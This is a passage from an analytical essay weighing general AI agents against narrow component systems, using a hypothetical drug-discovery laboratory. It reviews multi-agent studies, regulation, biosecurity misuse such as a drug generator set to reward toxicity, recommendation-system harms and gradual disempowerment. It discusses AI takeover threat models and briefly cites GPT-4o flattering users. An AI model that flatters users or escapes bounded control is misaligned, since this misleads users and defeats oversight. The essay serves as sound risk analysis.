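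Protein structure prediction is a counterexample, since the breakthrough came in 2020 from AlphaFold 2, a network that DeepMind designed specifically for that task. A general agent that needs a structure can call such a predictor as a tool, as a chemist would. General models may have an advantage mainly on tasks that people can state in words and where skills from other tasks help, while a specialist can do better when the data have an unusual form.

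These comparisons concern the range of a system's knowledge and tasks. A general model that solves an olympiad problem still works on one problem and then stops. Its success supports using a foundation model inside the synthesis planner, but it doesn't show that the planner would work better if it also pursued a ten-year goal and controlled a bank account.

### One agent or a team?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether several agents do better than one, by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without checking them. A centralised team had an orchestrator, the agents in a decentralised team debated with one another, and a hybrid team combined the two. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, team and task, with nine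 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every system had the same tools and the same limit on total reasoning rounds.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | about +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | about −11% |
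| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning how to craft objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change was −0.3%, but results varied greatly by task. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting an object is harder to divide. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, and used much of its budget on messages.

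Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, except in office work. A statistical model based on these patterns identified the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates. The two programming sets used just 20 tasks per combination, so small differences in their results mean little. Developers have since released more capable models, which should pass the 45% threshold on more kinds of task.

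In the study, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams, whose orchestrator could catch mistakes. But these factors are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that poor coordination caused, not counts of wrong results. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. For example, independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. After controlling for other variables, Kim and colleagues found no significant link between the amplification factor and success.

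### Paying for extra attempts

Teams often look better than they are because they use more computing power. A fair comparison would give a single model the same amount, for instance by having it answer a question several times and taking a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this problem. One of them had tested five debating agents on 14 combinations of model and question set. A vote on the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was correct 74.7% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for the debate and 67.0% for a single answer. The vote also used less computing power than the debate. Across the nine studies, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single models with repeated attempts or a comparable computing budget.

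Debate can reduce accuracy because agents sometimes persuade one another to abandon correct answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes this with a simple equation. Let *p* be the agents' accuracy before a round of debate, *a* the chance that a wrong agent becomes right, and *b* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, agents that start at 50% rise to 55%, while agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. The break-even point is *a* / (*a* + *b*), or about 67%. The equation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same however many agents are right, which is unlikely, but it suggests one reason teams might help weak models more than strong ones.

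Smaller studies mostly agree. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts, when both could use the same number of reasoning tokens. They predicted that teams would become competitive when a single agent couldn't make good use of all the information it had. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, all built on the same small model. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team made 1.8 times as many calls to the model.

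*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), by contrast, reports that debate beat voting by 1.3 percentage points with comparable compute on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. A method that passes answers through several layers of models gained 2.7 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found debate 1.5 points worse than voting on the same questions, so the result probably depends on the models and on how researchers measure compute.

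None of these studies compares the two laboratories. They mostly vary how general language models communicate, and barely test specialised programs with different training and information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages can't add information when every agent has the same evidence. The component laboratory's property predictor and synthesis planner learned from different data and don't debate each other, so most of the losses in these studies have no obvious counterpart there. A direct test would give both laboratories the same budget and diseases, then count the useful drug candidates each produces. Until someone runs that test, the evidence for components is strongest for work that divides into separate parts and weakest for long sequences in which each step depends on the last.

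### Could the law favour narrow systems?

If the market rewards autonomy, governments could make it more expensive. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed in a 2025 essay to restrict systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would cap the computing power for training and running AI models. He would also make developers of systems with all three properties liable for harm even without proof of negligence, while developers of systems that lacked at least one would face lighter rules. The single-agent laboratory would probably fall under the strict rules. The owner of the component laboratory would probably avoid them, and so would have a financial reason to keep using components.

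The boundaries would be hard to draw. A developer could register a planner and an executor as two narrow products and let customers connect them in a loop, so the rules would have to cover combinations too. Limits on computing power would miss a capable agent that was trained more efficiently. Ngo doubts that global coordination can stop people from building agents with open-ended goals, and a country that restricted them alone might lose the business. Hanson points out that the fixed cost of complying with regulation favours large firms, which could leave powerful AI in fewer hands. He would rather remove rules that encourage firms to grow, such as taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

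El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the European Union's AI Act does the opposite of what Aguirre wants. They argue that lobbying by the developers of large models left some specialised systems with more restrictions than general ones. They compare this to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an eye specialist to operate on eyes.

The complaint is partly fair. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and a small program that sorts job applications can be high-risk. But the same duties apply to a hiring tool built on a general model. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, and developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce systemic risks.

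The timing has since shifted in favour of specialised systems. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. For now, a general model can have duties under the Act that a specialised hiring program doesn't yet have. But the high-risk duties are only delayed, and the category still depends on a system's use, not on how far its goal extends. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so it may not distinguish between the two drug laboratories.

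## Which risks remain without a general agent?

If laws or prices led every company to build the component laboratory, AI would still cause harm in other ways. Drexler lists several in his 2019 report. Advanced services could help people who intend harm, and could disrupt jobs, businesses, privacy and military security even when nobody does. Some would please their users while making them worse off. Services could also make dangerous general agents easier to build, or begin to act like an agent once someone connects them, for example in a planning loop.

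Drexler doesn't think better components would solve all of these problems. A translation service can work as specified and still put translators out of work. Since there is no fault to repair and both the translators and the service's customers have legitimate interests, he treats this as a question for politics, law and economics. He considers it an especially hard problem that people may deliberately build adaptable agents with open-ended goals, such as making money. He hopes monitoring and design services will exist before such agents do and help to manage them. That is plausible, but the monitoring would have to catch every careless builder.

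### A drug generator with its objective reversed

The clearest example of misuse involves a component much like the laboratory's molecule generator. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how people could misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's software normally penalised molecules that it predicted to be toxic. For the talk, the company's scientists made the software reward toxicity instead (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*).

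Within hours the software had proposed about 40,000 molecules. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that were predicted to be more toxic. Fabio Urbina, one of the scientists, said the work was no different from how the company looked for drugs. He and his colleagues made none of the molecules and decided not to even narrow down the list on a computer.

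The software worked as intended when it searched for molecules with the properties its users requested, and the danger came entirely from the request. It had no goal of its own that could be misaligned, no long planning horizon and no access to the world beyond a list of results. The component laboratory's generator also takes desired property values as input, so a chemist could make the same request without breaking any rule in its specification. The laboratory relies on the chemist to approve each molecule, so this check does not protect against misuse by the chemist.

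The experiment is weaker evidence about weapons. The toxicities were only predictions, and the highest were probably overestimates. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly found theoretical possibilities unworkable in practice, and that regulation could be premature. Elana Fertig, a computational biologist, thought the software's speed could still help someone trying to make a weapon. Both may be right, since a list of candidates removes only one of the obstacles to making a weapon.

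King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) summarises the scientists' proposals. Developers would offer their models through a controlled interface and release code and data only on request. Companies would have a hotline for reporting suspicious work to the authorities, funding applications would discuss possible misuse, and universities would teach science students about misuse. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, added that an interface could be built to generate only molecules with low predicted toxicity, which applies the principle of least privilege to the user. This limit works while the developer runs the model, but not after someone has downloaded a copy and can rewrite the objective.

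### Specialised tools for biology

Many developers of biological tools let people download copies. These tools do jobs such as designing proteins or predicting the effects of mutations, and most are narrow components by any definition. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 such tools in 76 countries, and reports that developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

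RAND, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 of the most advanced AI biological tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", for tools that need individual follow-up. About 61.5% of the Red tools, which would be eight of the 13, were fully open source. The assessment found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers of riskier tools had not generally been more careful about access.

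Narrow systems have weaker protection against misuse than general ones. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* says that the major developers of general-purpose models train them to refuse harmful requests, while only 3% of 375 biological tools in one survey had any safeguards. Part of the reason may be technical. A general model receives a request in words and can sometimes recognise its purpose, but a predictor that receives only a molecular structure cannot tell whether the user wants to make a medicine or a poison. Narrow input keeps a component from reading malicious emails, but it also hides the user's intention. Developers can leave dangerous data out of the training set or vet users, though the report notes that many safeguards have had little testing and that users can remove them from models they have downloaded.

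Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues from such cases that the debate about artificial general intelligence distracts from nearer threats. An expert with bad intentions needs only a model that is very good at one dangerous subject. The article concedes that loss of control does depend on general intelligence. Its argument about experts is sound, but one of its other examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o flattering its users, involves a general-purpose model.

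A narrow tool also leaves much of the work to its user, some of which a general agent could take over. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools and make the tools' capabilities more accessible. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, found that specialised tools still outperformed large foundation models on particular biological tasks, while coding agents had made those tools easier to use. An agent combined with specialised tools could therefore be more dangerous than either alone. Automated laboratories for hire were still a limit, because they could run particular procedures but not the range of tasks a human researcher does.

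Doing without general agents would lower the risk only slightly if the main attackers are experts, but it could help a good deal if they are novices. Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables novices. Evaluations don't settle this debate, because they usually test one tool at a time.

Governments can also require checks at the point where a design becomes a physical object. In February 2026, US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require companies that make custom DNA to screen orders and verify customers. Analysts cited by Teran expect gaps, because a list of known threats may not cover newly designed ones. Even so, a screening company doesn't need to know which AI system produced an order, so its check applies equally to narrow tools, general agents and people working without AI. AI can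 also strengthen defences. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its programme for the United States and called for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance, diagnostics and medicines.

### Recommendation systems

A recommendation system can do harm even when nobody misuses it. It chooses which posts or videos a person sees next, and platforms usually score it on things they can measure, such as clicks and replies. The system can only rank items, but the largest platforms apply such rankings to billions of people.

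Twitter, now called X, published some of the weights in its ranking program in 2023. They included:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply) + other terms

Suppose a reader has a 20% chance of liking a recipe and a 1% chance of replying to it. Ignoring the other terms, the recipe scores 0.235. An insulting political post with a 5% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a reply scores 1.375, nearly six times as much. The program would put the insult first even if the reader would rather have seen the recipe. (The other terms included large penalties for posts that people would probably report or ask to see less of.)

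In a study published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking showed people more political posts that were angry and hostile, and people did not prefer the political posts it chose, which is direct evidence of a gap between the proxy and what users wanted. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in 2022 that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Their estimate supports Drexler's worry about seductive services, although it covers whole apps and doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

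Effects on political attitudes are harder to establish. In late 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, switched a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that the experiment had not compared the chronological feed with Meta's usual algorithm, because Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to reduce unreliable news.

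A more recent experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, suggests another explanation. Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted some of their political opinions in a conservative direction. The reverse switch had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following accounts that the algorithm had already led them to. Turning a ranking algorithm off may therefore reveal little about what it did while it was on. Neither change significantly affected how much people disliked the other party.

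Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect on dislike of the other party in a 2025 study of about 1,200 users of X. For ten days during the 2024 election campaign, a browser extension moved posts hostile to political opponents or democratic norms up or down in people's feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them cooler by a similar amount.

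Together, the experiments show that rankings can change what people see and how long they stay, and can sometimes shift their opinions slightly. They don't show that recommendation systems caused the political divisions of the past two decades. But they can't rule out larger effects, because everyone in an experiment still lives among people who use the ordinary feed, reads news written for it and votes for politicians who campaign on it.

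A ranking system is harder to analyze for safety than the temperature controller because it acts on people, who change what they like, post and believe in response. An engineer can measure how fast a vessel heats up and prove a limit on the controller's effects, whereas nobody has a comparable model of people. Restricting the system to ranking posts prevents it from stealing money or copying itself, but does not usefully limit its effects on people.

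### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Many narrow AI systems might together change a society in ways nobody chose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future this way, even if no AI system tries to take control.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people, however imperfectly. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these institutions depend on people's work. The second reason, in their view, matters more and is easier to overlook. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Companies therefore need people as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology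 needs living followers, so one that destroys its own community tends to disappear with it.

AI that replaces people in these roles would weaken each form of dependence. The process could start with a drug company:

1. The company stops asking chemists to approve each molecule, because a rival without that step is faster.
2. Other industries do the same, so wages fall as a share of income and the government gets more of its tax from companies that run AI.
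3. The companies use their profits to lobby for lighter rules and to win over public opinion.
4. People who no longer work can't strike and have less to spend. Many depend on payments from a government that no longer depends much on them.

Every component could meet its specification throughout. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that, with AI systems in general, society can drift away from human interests while each system does what its operator asked. They compare the government in the last step to states that live on oil revenue, which are often less attentive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

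Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but have less and less say in decisions. In the worse one, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Checks between institutions may not prevent either outcome. For example, a state that supports people who have lost their jobs solves an economic problem, but it also gains more power over them.

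None of this requires a general agent, but it does require AI that can do most human work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete with people in nearly every kind of thinking. Drexler's comprehensive services could compete that broadly, though five laboratory programs couldn't. His plan keeps people in charge of strategic decisions, which would preserve some of their influence for as long as competition allowed them to keep making those decisions.

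Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and building AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mainly stopgaps, because companies would gain by evading them and a country that adopted them alone could fall behind. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

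Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account overstates how much technology determines events. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, often before the technology arrives. A bank can fail because customers believe it will fail, and fear of AI could similarly change the course of AI. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it.

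This is a good objection to treating the four steps as a forecast. A chemists' union could stop the first one, and a government could reverse the second. But Jedlička somewhat understates the resistance in the original account. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, regulation and protest, and argue that these will lose their force as employers and governments come to need people less. Opposition would then have to succeed early, while people still have something to withhold. Jedlička himself thinks the conflict over AI could cause the most serious disruption.

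### Components that never refuse

The decline in dependence could also benefit a small group. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't mistreat its soldiers and police too badly, because they may rebel or refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove much of that limit. A face-recognition program, a system that predicts protests and an autonomous drone can all be narrow components that don't seek power. A ruler would value them for doing exactly what their specifications require, so making them more reliable would increase the danger.

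Economic power could still become concentrated without a general agent, although components from many independent suppliers could spread it more widely than one general agent would. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that software companies gain from owning many connected products, since each makes the others more valuable, and that critics worry about the market power this creates. Connections between products also spread security failures. After the 2023 break-in to Microsoft's online email service, they warned that a customer of a highly connected cloud could suffer even if it used only some of the services. In biology, Teran expects private datasets to become a major source of advantage, which could concentrate the best specialised tools in a few wealthy companies.

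### What changes, and who should take care

Bounded components make it much harder for an AI system to escape human control, but they have less effect on harms that come from a user's request or from how people organise their work.

The law often imposes a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. The last column of the table lists who is best placed to take those steps. They may not be the people a court would hold liable today.

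| Risk | Effect of the component approach | Mechanism | Who should carry the duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a misaligned agent | Lowers it, if tasks and access stay bounded | No component has the goal, abilities and access that a takeover needs, although ready-made parts make an agent easier to build | Developers of general agents; anyone who connects components in an open-ended loop |
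| Failure between components | Raises it | More handoffs, and no component's specification covers the whole | The company that combines and operates them |
| Misuse | Leaves it for experts; may lower it for novices | A tool serves whoever sets its objective, but leaves more of the work to the user | Tool developers and hosts; suppliers of DNA and chemicals |
| Wrong proxy | Leaves it, but makes it easier to detect | A narrow score still omits things people value, but engineers can log and check it | Whoever chooses the score and profits from it |
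| Concentration of power | Leaves it; may raise it if a few firms own the best components | Obedient systems replace people who might refuse, whatever their design | Legislatures, courts and competition authorities; suppliers to police and armies |
| Gradual loss of influence | Leaves it | A full set of services can replace human work as thoroughly as an agent | Governments acting together, since no single company controls the outcome |

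These entries assume a careful version of the component approach. If a company lets an orchestrator choose its own tools and goals, the first row no longer applies.

Responsibility is easiest to assign when one company picks the objective, runs the system and earns the money, as with a recommendation system. It is hardest to assign for gradual loss of control, in the last row. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this risk as unintentional and not caused by any single agent. It concludes that much of the work has to happen "downstream", by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. A developer's safety tests could do little to achieve either.

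Combined systems fall between these extremes. Bengio and colleagues note that when several agents are involved, it may be hard to establish how and when a failure occurred, and so who should pay for it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes it easier to decide who should pay. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole. If a company sold the component laboratory and it caught fire although every part worked as specified, the claim would probably have to be against that company. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion probably covers many of the biological tools that university researchers give away.
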